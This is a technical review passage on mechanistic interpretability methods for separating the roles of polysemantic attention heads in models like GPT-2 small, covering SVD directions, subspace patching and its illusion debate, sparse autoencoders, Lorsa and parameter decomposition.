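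The list can also show that a head attends to one token for two separate reasons. If the aunt is called "Aunt Mary Sue", the model has to continue a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Query features for "Mary" match key features for "the token after 'Mary'", and query features for the name of an aunt or uncle match key features for the same thing. The cross terms are weak, so the two matches contribute almost independently to the attention score, but replacing the whole query would remove both.

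QK attributions explain attention scores better than they explain attention weights, because a token's weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A token can get a high weight because the others scored low. The researchers can inspect the terms at every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find which other tokens matter. Luger and colleagues raise a related possibility, that a head might attend to A if it is present and otherwise to B, just by giving A a higher score, which would never show up when looking at one pair of tokens at a time.

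A newer approach, from *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), needs no learned dictionary. It compares how queries and keys vary together when a chosen feature is present and when it is absent, with everything else held constant. The difference isolates the directions the feature occupies in the queries and in the keys. The analyst has to choose the feature in advance, whereas QK attributions can reveal features that nobody expected.

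### Roles that share all three parts

Patching queries, keys and values separately splits each of a head's roles into steps, but it doesn't separate the roles from each other. The line-width head has three roles, which form separate clusters in its queries, keys and outputs. If its single node is replaced with query, key and value nodes, each new node still serves all three roles.

The split is more informative when a head's roles share either the QK or the OV circuit. The answer-selection head seems to copy what it attends to in all its uses, so any difference between them must come from how it computes its attention pattern, and the analyst can concentrate on the QK circuit.

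Adding token positions separates the roles of the line-width head when they occur at different tokens, such as "776" and a line break. It can't separate roles that are active at the same token, because their contributions are added in one query vector, $q = q_A + q_B$, and a query patch replaces the sum. This happens in the vision-language model, where the query at the shape word moves the request and the finished pointer about equally in five heads. Removing one and keeping the other requires replacing only some directions of the vector.

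## Splitting a head into directions

An attention head in GPT-2 small reads and writes through 64 dimensions. If two roles use different directions in that space, an analyst can separate them even when both are active at the same token. Finding the directions is the hard part. An analyst can compute them from the head's weights with singular value decomposition (SVD), or use optimization to find the direction that best controls the model's answer.

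### Singular value decomposition

SVD writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The vectors $v_k$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and so are the vectors $u_k$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ are positive numbers, listed from largest to smallest. Each piece is a rank-one map. It measures how much of $v_k$ the input contains, multiplies that by $\sigma_k$ and writes the result along $u_k$. For example,

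$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

One piece reads the sum of the two inputs and writes twice that sum to the first output. The other reads the second input minus the first and writes the result to the second output. Their singular values are 2.83 and 1.41, respectively. Given the input (3, 1), the matrix returns (8, −2), and deleting the piece that reads the difference leaves (8, 0).

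In a head's OV matrix, each piece reads one direction at the attended token and writes one direction at the destination. In the QK matrix, each piece pairs a query direction with a key direction, so the attention score (before scaling) is

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

Both matrices are 768 by 768 in GPT-2 small, but each has only 64 pieces because the head works in 64 dimensions.

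### Channels between heads

Before anyone used these pieces to split heads, researchers used them to find out how heads communicate. Elhage and colleagues had proposed a composition score, which measures from the weights alone how strongly a later head reads what an earlier one writes. If $W_1$ is the earlier head's OV matrix and $W_2$ is the matrix through which the later head reads, the score is

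$$\text{CS} = \frac{\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_1 \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. On GPT-2 small the score was mostly noise. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that pairs of heads known to interact in the IOI circuit scored no higher than random pairs.

The results changed when they replaced $W_1$ with one of its 64 pieces at a time. One piece of S-inhibition head 8.6, which they call 8.6.2, had a composition score with name mover 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces. The other S-inhibition heads also had one or two dominant pieces. Duplicate-token head 3.0 composed with the S-inhibition heads mainly through two pieces. The method failed only for composition through keys, where they found no dominant piece connecting previous-token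 heads to induction heads.

They then deleted the dominant pieces one at a time and measured how much more head 9.9 attended to the right name than to the wrong one. Deleting a single piece generally lowered this preference by 7% to 14%, although deleting only the piece from head 7.3 had little effect. These drops are modest, but the other S-inhibition heads were still working.

A stronger experiment replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one output direction. Scaling it one way made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. This direction therefore encodes position rather than a particular name. Random heads and other components didn't have this effect. The same mechanism also helps the model pick items from a list, so its role isn't limited to IOI.

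This is encouraging for an analyst who wants to split a head. The S-inhibition role of these heads seems to need only one or two of 64 directions, which leaves the others available for unrelated roles, such as the phrases of reasoning that the SAE survey linked to head 7.9. But the researchers looked for the direction of a role they already knew, and didn't determine what the remaining directions were for.

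*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) points out that the composition score also gives more weight to directions with large singular values and changes when the weights are rescaled, which affects which pieces stand out. The paper proposes comparing the whole 64-dimensional spaces instead, by summing the squared cosines of the angles between them. This measure gave high scores to connections from previous-token heads to induction heads through the keys, where Merullo and colleagues had found nothing. The two measures barely agreed among the highest-scoring pairs. The new measure seems better at finding which heads interact, but it gives only one number for each pair, so it can't separate either head's roles.

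### Masks over singular directions

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, asked which singular directions a model needs for a task. They decomposed every head and MLP in GPT-2 small, after adding a constant 1 to each input so that the matrices could include the bias terms. Each direction then got a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1, and training adjusted the masks while the model's weights stayed fixed. The loss was

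$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_m) + \lambda \sum_k m_k,$$

where $P$ is the full model's prediction and $P_m$ is the prediction with the masks in place. The first term keeps the predictions close to the original. The second makes every open mask cost something, so directions that don't affect the predictions close.

The masks work differently in the two halves of a head. On the OV side, closing a mask swaps in the value from a corrupted prompt. If $c$ is the attention-weighted average of the clean inputs and $c^*$ is its corrupted version, the output is

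$$h = \sum_k \sigma_k \left[ m_k\,(v_k \cdot c) + (1 - m_k)(v_k \cdot c^*) \right] u_k.$$

On the QK side, closing a mask removes the term from the attention score. Ahmad and colleagues explain this asymmetry by noting that all of a head's scores go through a single softmax, so adding scores from the corrupted prompt would mix two attention patterns in one head. The clean and corrupted prompts are also so similar that the corrupted scores might stand in for the clean ones, and training would then close the mask of a useful direction.

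In effect, the method resample-ablates OV directions and zero-ablates QK directions. As with any resample ablation, an OV direction that writes the same thing on both prompts seems unimportant. For example, one direction of head 11.7 has a large singular value (22) and promotes "her" and "herself", but its average activation is almost the same in masculine contexts (0.755) as in feminine ones (0.774). Its mask closed almost completely. This shows that the direction doesn't help the model choose between "he" and "she", but it may still have another role.

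The researchers trained the masks on three tasks, all of which earlier sections have described:

| Task | Directions closed | KL divergence from the full model | Accuracy, masked and full model | Same prediction as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 77% |
| Greater-Than | 95.2% | 0.23 | – | 33% |
| Gender pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 86% |

The pronoun result is good and the IOI result is decent. On IOI, the heads whose masks stayed open were mostly those in the known circuit. On Greater-Than, the masked model gave the full model's answer only a third of the time. Many years are correct on that task, so a different answer may still be correct, but the paper's description of the impact as minimal is too generous. The circuits are also still large. GPT-2 small has roughly 37,000 such directions, counting the MLPs, so the 9% kept for IOI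 is about 3,000 directions.

### Functions proposed for head 9.6

Ahmad and colleagues then looked inside individual heads. Name mover 9.6 had three QK directions that they could interpret:

| Direction | Mask | Proposed function | Evidence on IOI prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | Detects the start of the text | Scores the first token far above all others |
| 7 | 0.64 | Separates people from actions | Averages +3.5 for names and −4.4 for verbs |
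| 28 | 0.97 | Marks names | Scores 5.2 for the first "Kevin" and 0.5 for "the" |

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the head performs several independent computations. The directions respond to different things, but they don't look like unrelated roles. A name mover has to attend to a name, and preferring names to verbs and scoring names highly are both parts of that job. A head usually attends to the start of the text when it has nothing to copy. The researchers report that directions 1 and 7 behave consistently across tasks, but they studied only three tasks with narrow sets of prompts, so their results are little evidence about roles that the head might have on ordinary text. They also acknowledge that they haven't established what each direction causes.

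Some of the other labels have weaker support. One direction of head 10.0 is labelled as favouring the indirect object, but it gave that name the higher score in only 54% to 59% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance.

The evidence for OV directions on the pronoun task is better because it includes an intervention. Head 9.7 has one direction that promotes "he" and "his" and another that promotes "they" and "their", while head 10.9 has two that promote "she" and "her". For the gendered directions, the researchers replaced each activation with its average in sentences about the other gender and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. They also tried multiplying the change:

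| Size of the change | "He" predictions that became "she" | "She" predictions that became "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| Doubled | 100% | 67.0% |
| Five times | 100% | 100% |

At their natural size, the directions account for most of the pronoun choice in masculine contexts but little of it in feminine ones. The complete reversal that the paper emphasises requires a change several times larger than the model produces by itself. This reversal shows that the directions *can* control the pronoun, which isn't surprising because they were selected for promoting pronouns.

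### Tracing one prompt at a time

A mask is the same for every prompt in a dataset, so it can't show that a head uses one direction on some prompts and a different one on others. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, improves on attention-causal communication (ACC), which two of the same researchers introduced in 2025. Both methods look for the information that makes a head attend from one token to another. For one head and one pair of tokens, ACC++ works like this:

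1. Write the residual stream at the attending token as a sum of the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, plus the token's own embedding.
2. Project each of these outputs onto each singular direction of the head's QK matrix. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, using averaged gradients as EAP-IG does.
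4. Remove the strongest signal, recompute the weight, and repeat until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit.
5. Do the same for the attended token, and then for the earlier heads that sent the signals.

ACC chose the components and the directions separately, and it used a linear approximation to the softmax. ACC++ considers them together and computes the real attention weight, which excludes many unnecessary edges. It needs a single run of the model and no corrupted prompt. On IOI prompts, the average circuits were much smaller:

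| Model | Edges with ACC | Edges with ACC++ | Interpretable ACC++ signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

To judge whether a signal was interpretable, the researchers had a language model describe it from the passages where it was strongest. A signal passed if a language model acting as judge matched the description to those passages significantly more often than to random ones. This test is lenient, yet more than two thirds of the signals in the largest model failed it.

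GPT-2 small's IOI circuits fall into two groups, depending on whether the indirect object comes before or after the subject. The most relevant finding for polysemantic heads is that name mover 9.9 is in both groups, but the combined signals reaching its query point in roughly opposite directions in the two. When the indirect object comes second, four heads mark it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and S-inhibition head 8.6 adds a matching signal at the final "to". When it comes first, the circuit uses vaguer cues about sentence structure.

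A diagram with one node for head 9.9 would hide this difference. But the difference isn't evidence of two roles, because the head finds the right name and copies it in both cases. We would also expect opposite signals from a single position direction like the one in head 8.10, which selects one name or the other depending on its sign. In a multilingual model, Franco and colleagues similarly found that English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts share components but partly use different signals.

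Each edge in an ACC++ circuit explains why a head attends where it does, so information that matters only through a head's values, such as much of what the S-inhibition heads copy, doesn't appear as an edge. The method also doesn't trace what made an MLP produce a signal, and the researchers set the threshold by a rule of thumb.

### Subspace patching and distributed alignment search

SVD takes its directions from the weights. The alternative is to look for a direction that carries a particular piece of information, wherever it happens to point. Subspace patching tests such a direction. Let $a$ be an activation in the run under study, $a'$ the same activation on another prompt, and $v$ a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

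$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + \left(v \cdot a' - v \cdot a\right) v.$$

This replaces the part of the activation along $v$ and leaves the part orthogonal to $v$ unchanged. Patching a multidimensional subspace does the same for several directions at once.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds $v$ by training. The experimenter picks a variable, such as which name comes first in an IOI prompt, and collects pairs of prompts that differ in it. Training then adjusts $v$ until patching along it changes the model's output as changing the variable would. Yao and colleagues used a search of this kind to find the single direction that carries verb agreement in a head of Pythia-1B.

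An analyst could train one direction for each suspected role of a polysemantic head and patch the directions separately. However, training selects for directions that change the answer, and a direction can do that even if the model does not otherwise use it.

### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network that copies its input to explain how this happens. The network turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The information travels through $h_3$. The output ignores $h_1$, so this direction is causally disconnected. Changing $h_2$ would affect the output, but $h_2$ is always zero, so this direction is dormant.

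Patching from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5. A successful patch of $x$ would give the same output, but here $h_3$ hasn't changed. The patch carried a difference between the two runs from the disconnected part into the dormant part.

They found the same thing in GPT-2 small, in the MLP of layer 8. It sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to IOI. The researchers trained a direction there to carry the order of the names, and for comparison they trained another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured the percentage fall in the logit difference on prompts with new names and sentence templates, where 100% means that the two names tie:

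| What they patched at the final token | Fall in the logit difference | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its causally connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

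Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, while patching one trained direction removed nearly half of that preference. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed its disconnected part, which doesn't affect the layer's output. The layer has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of its hidden space is disconnected. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

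The direction in the residual stream passed these tests. Its effect hardly depended on the part of it that the name movers' queries ignore. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads write to it in normal runs. This evidence is convincing because it connects the direction to the heads that write and read it, instead of relying on the final answer.

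### The reply to the illusion argument

Several developers of DAS objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the effects given this label are real facts about distributed representations. Activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part too. In the copying network, they remove the disconnected part of $h_3$, the direction that carries the information, and find that only 20% of its effect remains, so $h_3$ would also count as an illusion by this test.

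The 20% figure depends on whether one rescales the direction after removing part of it. The removal shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues leave it short. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, restores the full effect. But rescaling also restores the full effect for the supposedly illusory direction, because this network's output depends on only one direction. The test can't distinguish the two directions with or without rescaling, so the objection holds for the toy network even though the 20% figure doesn't. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden values swaps the two directions.

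Wu and colleagues also argue that the real experiment failed to find anything. The trained MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, while they report about 85% on a comparable measure in their work on a different model. Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit difference, arguing that circuits usually have several parts that contribute to the same signal, so one part that moves the logit difference halfway matters even if it rarely switches the answer.

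Both sides have a point about terminology, but the result with random weights seems hard to rebut. Random weights can't contain a learned role, so a large effect from a trained direction doesn't by itself show that the layer had one.

Attention heads are somewhat safer than MLPs in this respect. A head in GPT-2 small turns 64 values into 768, so its output matrix doesn't have to discard any direction. But the queries of the three name movers together read only 192 of the 768 dimensions, so a trained direction in a head's output could still combine a part that doesn't affect those queries with a part that normally stays constant.

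### When one direction does more than the whole

Another odd result in the table above is that patching one direction in the residual stream had a larger effect (140.7%) than patching all of it (123.6%). *Whose Effect Is It?*, by Tanyel and Ayvaz, explains how a part can have a larger effect than the whole.

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two runs' activations and $w$ the gradient of the answer. To first order, meaning that one ignores curvature, patching along $d$ has the effect

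$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

For a complete set of orthogonal directions, these effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of patching everything. The effect of one direction exceeds this total exactly when the other effects sum to a negative number.

Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and the answer depends equally on both coordinates, so $w = (1, 1)$. Patching everything has an effect of 1. Patching only the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.21, and patching only the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.21. The subspace illusion has the geometry of a second case, where the answer depends only on the second coordinate, so $w = (0, 1)$. Patching everything then has no effect, but patching only the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5.

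The value of −0.21 arises because the halfway direction moves the activation along the second coordinate, where the two prompts don't differ, and the remaining direction moves it back. It isn't a sign of a second role working against the first, as in the heads described in earlier sections. The agreement head in Pythia-1B gave a similar result, although Yao and colleagues used mean ablation there. One trained direction had a slightly larger effect than the whole head, and the other dimensions had a slightly negative effect. This doesn't establish that the head has a small role that favours the wrong verb.

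How far a trained direction's effect exceeds that of the whole state depends largely on the training loss. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on the last state before the output in 14 models. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, keeps falling as the effect grows. With this loss, the direction's effect exceeded the whole-state effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 3 depending on the model. When they started from the same directions but used a loss that targets the whole-state effect, the median effect was within 3% of it.

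In six smaller models, patching a direction trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Much of the excess came from changes in attention. In a review that reads "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", patching the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, while patching one trained direction produced 86%. Holding later attention patterns fixed reduced the direction's effect to 9%. Patching the direction had made later tokens attend more to "cherished" than patching the whole state did.

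They recommend a check for any trained direction:

1. Patch the whole state at the same location and measure the effect, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence. Use the larger contribution as the reference, with a confidence interval.
2. Divide the direction's effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference isn't clearly above zero but the direction's effect is, don't treat the direction as evidence that the model uses the location.

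In each case they also recommend repeating the patch with later attention frozen, to see how much of the effect depends on that attention. For the MLP direction in the IOI experiment, even a simple comparison with patching the whole layer is a warning, because the whole-layer patch doesn't lower the logit difference. Patching the residual-stream direction has an effect about 14% larger than patching the whole state, but this doesn't count against the direction, since the evidence for it doesn't rest only on the size of its effect.

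The check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction matches the variable. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the residual stream, not the outputs of individual heads. Their algebra applies to any activation vector, including a head's output, but their counts don't show how often directions trained inside heads are inflated. In a head with several roles, the whole-head effect is also harder to interpret as a reference, because it includes all the roles that differ between the two prompts. A direction that isolates one of two opposing roles should have a larger effect than the whole head. The analyst can't distinguish that case from an inflated direction by effect size alone, and so also needs prompts that change one role's information at a time.

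### Whether singular directions match roles

SVD avoids this problem because it doesn't train the directions to have an effect, although masks can still select among them. But it requires all the directions to be at right angles, even though later components can separate two roles as long as their output directions aren't parallel.

Suppose a head has two roles. Role A reads the first input and writes (1, 0), and role B reads the second input and writes (0.6, 0.8), so their output directions are 53 degrees apart. The matrix is

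$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

and SVD divides the output between two pieces, with singular values of 1.26 and 0.63:

| Active role | Head's output | Written by piece 1 | Written by piece 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.2, −0.4) |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.4) | (−0.2, 0.4) |

The larger piece writes exactly the same thing for both roles, so deleting it would damage both, and an analyst who tried to name it would find a mixture. Even if the roles are at right angles, SVD has no unique answer when they are equally strong, because any rotation of the two directions is as valid as the original pair.

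Real heads also show the reverse mismatch, with one job spread over several directions. On Greater-Than prompts, head 9.1 has to attend to the last two digits of the starting year. Ahmad and colleagues found six QK directions that each gave those digits the highest score in more than 70% of prompts. Five had masks at 1.00, and the sixth had a mask near zero even though it picked out the digits 91% of the time. Counting active directions would make this one job look like five, while selecting directions by attention scores alone would include the sixth, which the masked model doesn't need.

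However, Merullo and colleagues found single pieces that carried a clear position signal, and most ACC++ signals use only one singular direction. Both results concern communication between heads, where one direction may be enough to carry a simple signal. They make singular directions a good place to start looking for a role, but don't show that each direction is a role.

SVD also treats the QK and OV matrices separately. A full role includes both where the head attends and what it writes, but SVD doesn't show which QK direction belongs with which OV direction. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 would be a good test because researchers already know three of its behaviours. Turning off the directions assigned to joining up years should stop that behaviour and leave the head's response to newlines intact. If no set of singular directions does this, the analyst needs directions that don't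 have to be at right angles, such as those a sparse autoencoder learns.

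## Using learned features in place of heads

A sparse autoencoder can learn directions from the output of a whole attention layer, regardless of the boundaries between heads. Each of these directions, or features, may match part of what one head does or something that several heads do together. If an analyst uses these features as the nodes of a circuit, they no longer need to label a head that has several roles.

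### Attention-output features

The SAEs in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* work this way. Each one reads the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined end to end into one vector $z$, and rewrites it as

$$z = \sum_a f_a\, d_a + b + \varepsilon.$$

As in QK attributions, $f_a$ is the activity of feature $a$, $d_a$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the error. In GPT-2 small, 3 to 21 features are active at a typical token, depending on the layer. The researchers trained SAEs on the heads' joined outputs, rather than on each head separately, to avoid missing features that several heads write together.

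The SAE computes $f_a$ by taking the dot product of $z$ with a learned vector $w_a$, adding a constant and setting negative results to zero. Since $z$ consists of one block per head, and each block is a weighted sum of values, the dot product at position $i$ splits into

$$w_a \cdot z = \sum_k \sum_{j \le i} A^{(k)}_{ij} \left( w_{a,k} \cdot v^{(k)}_j \right),$$

where $w_{a,k}$ is the block of $w_a$ for head $k$. Each term belongs to one head and one source token. Adding up a head's terms gives that head's contribution to the feature on this prompt, and adding up a token's terms gives the token's contribution. This is direct feature attribution. The weight-based score in the survey of GPT-2 small's heads is the same for every prompt, but these contributions can change from one prompt to the next.

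For example, one feature in a two-layer model predicts "board" by induction. Head 1.6, an induction head, accounts for 94% of the variation in the feature's activity, and most of that comes from earlier "board" tokens. The feature therefore captures a small part of what one head does. An analyst who freezes the attention patterns and normalisation can repeat the calculation for features in earlier attention layers and trace a circuit back towards the input. This method can't trace through MLPs, because they aren't linear.

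### The positional signal in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found that the duplicate-token and induction heads send later heads a signal about where the repeated name first appeared. They didn't work out whether the signal encodes the position of the first mention in the sentence, its distance from the second mention, or something else.

Kissane and colleagues looked for the signal in layer 5, which contains three of the circuit's four induction heads:

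1. They replaced the layer's attention output with its features plus the error term, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.
2. At the second mention of the name, they set one feature at a time to zero. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Removing the error term had a minor effect by comparison.
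3. They used path patching to remove features only from the values of the S-inhibition heads. The same three features stood out.
4. They read passages that activate the three features. All three respond to repeated tokens. Two seem to respond when the first mention came before "and", and the third when it came after.

This suggested that the signal marks which side of "and" the repeated name was on.

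The researchers then tested the idea without SAEs by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention with outputs from altered prompts. On their scale, 100% is the normal logit difference and 0% is the logit difference when these outputs are set to zero.

In the first test, they replaced all the names, added filler text at the start, and added more filler between the two mentions of the repeated name, all at once. The repeated name stayed on the same side of "and", and the model kept 93% of the logit difference. This rules out absolute position and distance as the main signal, but not name order, because the name after "and" in these prompts is also the second name.

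The second test changed only one word, replacing "and" with "alongside". If the signal were just name order, this should have made little difference, but the model kept only 43%. With other replacements, it kept between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus").

The signal clearly depends on "and", but it doesn't seem to depend on "and" alone, since a good part of it remains when "and" is gone. The identity of the repeated name is unlikely to explain what remains, because replacing all the names was one of the changes that left 93% of the signal intact. The model may treat words like "plus" as partial substitutes for "and", or name order may contribute after all.

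Even so, this improves on the analysis by heads. Patching whole heads had shown which heads carry the signal, and the features suggested a specific meaning for it that the researchers could test on new prompts.

### Three other ways to divide an attention layer

Attention-output SAEs describe what a layer writes. Three newer methods are meant to describe how information moves as well. Jermyn and colleagues developed multi-token transcoders and used them for the comparison between single-head and many-head features. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* introduced low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divided up a model's weights instead of its activations.

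| Method | Unit | Treatment of attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | One direction in the joined output of a layer's heads | Takes them as given |
| Multi-token transcoder | One direction read, one direction written, and a fixed mix of heads | Mixes the model's own patterns |
| Lorsa | A small attention head that reads one direction and writes one | Learns new patterns, which groups of units share |
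| Parameter decomposition | A rank-one piece of a weight matrix | Splits each attention score into pairs of pieces |

**Multi-token transcoders.** A transcoder is a learned stand-in that predicts a layer's output from its input by way of features. The multi-token version also moves features between tokens. If $f_a(j)$ is the activity of feature $a$ at source token $j$, the output at position $i$ is, apart from constants,

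$$\sum_a d_a \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_k c_{a,k}\, A^{(k)}_{ij} \Big) f_a(j).$$

The numbers $c_{a,k}$ set how much feature $a$ uses the attention pattern of head $k$. They are fixed after training, so each feature, unlike an SAE feature, has the same relation to the heads on every prompt.

Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000 learned features on an 18-layer model. The induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several often used almost exactly the same mix of heads. Another common type attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. No single head's attention pattern can do this, because attention weights are never negative. The researchers don't know what these features are for.

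**Lorsa.** Lorsa replaces a layer's heads with thousands of small ones. Each unit reads one direction $w_v$ and writes one direction $w_o$:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output} = s_i\, w_o.$$

Only the units with the largest $s_i$ contribute at each token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of a layer, and 64 are active at a time. The units compute their own attention patterns, but each group of 64 shares one set of query and key weights.

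Many of the units are narrower versions of known heads. One does induction only for the word "you", and its output comes almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7. In Llama-3.1-8B, three units respond to the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

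The Lorsa paper is inconsistent about how many units span several heads. The main text gives a share of about 25%, but the data in an appendix imply about half. The appendix reports how many of the original heads are needed to account for 90% of each unit's output: one for about half the units, two for a quarter, and three or more for the remaining quarter.

**Parameter decomposition.** Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

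$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top,$$

where a piece reads along $V_c$ and writes along $U_c$. This resembles singular value decomposition, but the pieces don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. During training, a second network estimates which pieces matter at each token. The method then removes the others, wholly or partly, in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do the most damage. The model's predictions should stay nearly the same each time.

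The query matrix in this method covers all the heads of a layer, so one piece can serve several heads. Leaving out the encoding of position, the attention score of head $h$ becomes

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{c,\,c'} (V_{Q,c} \cdot x_i)\,\big(U^{h}_{Q,c} \cdot U^{h}_{K,c'}\big)\,(V_{K,c'} \cdot x_j).$$

Only the middle factor depends on the head. A pair of pieces, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix, responds to the same thing in every head, but its weight can differ between heads.

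The researchers applied this to a small language model with four layers of six heads. Head 1.1 is a typical previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the token just before. One pair, made up of a query piece and a key piece, accounts for this behaviour. The same query piece also pairs with a different key piece, which is active on punctuation, brackets and newlines, and this second pair helps draw attention to the last break in the text. Pairs are a better unit than single pieces here, because an analyst who used single pieces as nodes would find that the query piece has two roles, just like the head.

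### Reconstruction error

Features can explain only the part of an attention layer's output that they reconstruct, and on IOI prompts they often reconstructed too little. When Kissane and colleagues replaced one layer's output at a time with its SAE reconstruction, without the error term, the logit difference stayed close to normal for layers 1 to 6 but fell noticeably for layers 0, 7 and 8. It rose for later layers, but the KL divergence was high, so the researchers think the reconstructions were damaging the model there too.

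The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10, so the researchers couldn't build a complete IOI circuit out of features. They suspect that late layers need a separate feature for each name, and that most names are too rare for the SAE to learn.

Including the error terms as nodes in a circuit can hide this problem, because the circuit then matches the model exactly on the prompt under study, however poor the features are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, discusses earlier feature circuits whose interpreted part had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted that model, which means that much of the computation ran through parts nobody had interpreted.

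Lorsa also has errors. In one comparison, it left about 11% of the variation in the attention output unexplained. Its errors tend to occur on the same tokens as those of an SAE trained on the same layer, so the two methods may be missing the same things.

How closely a parameter decomposition matches the original model depends on how many pieces stay in place. The original model's loss was 2.71. With all the pieces it was 2.72, but with each piece scaled by its estimated importance it was 2.99, which the original model had reached after 9% of its training. The decomposition also fails when the search for damaging combinations runs longer. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. The researchers argue that complete robustness to such a search wouldn't be desirable, but it isn't clear how much robustness would be enough.

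### Attention patterns left unexplained

Attention-output SAEs don't show why a head attends where it does, and neither do multi-token transcoders, because they reuse the model's attention patterns. This matters for heads whose roles differ mainly in where they attend. In the docstring model, features might show that head 1.4 copies a different word at the comma than at "param", but they wouldn't explain what makes it switch.

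Lorsa learns its own query and key weights but doesn't simplify them much. Giving a unit fewer query and key dimensions than the original heads made its predictions much worse, so each unit still needs 64 dimensions to compute its attention pattern, even though it writes only one direction. The researchers also looked for units that affect other units' queries or keys, as previous-token heads do for induction heads, but didn't find any.

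QK attributions can partly explain why a unit attends where it does. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes circuits for Qwen3-1.7B that combine Lorsa units with transcoders for the MLPs. For each Lorsa unit, the site lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to its attention. Like other QK attributions, these lists leave out how tokens compete for attention.

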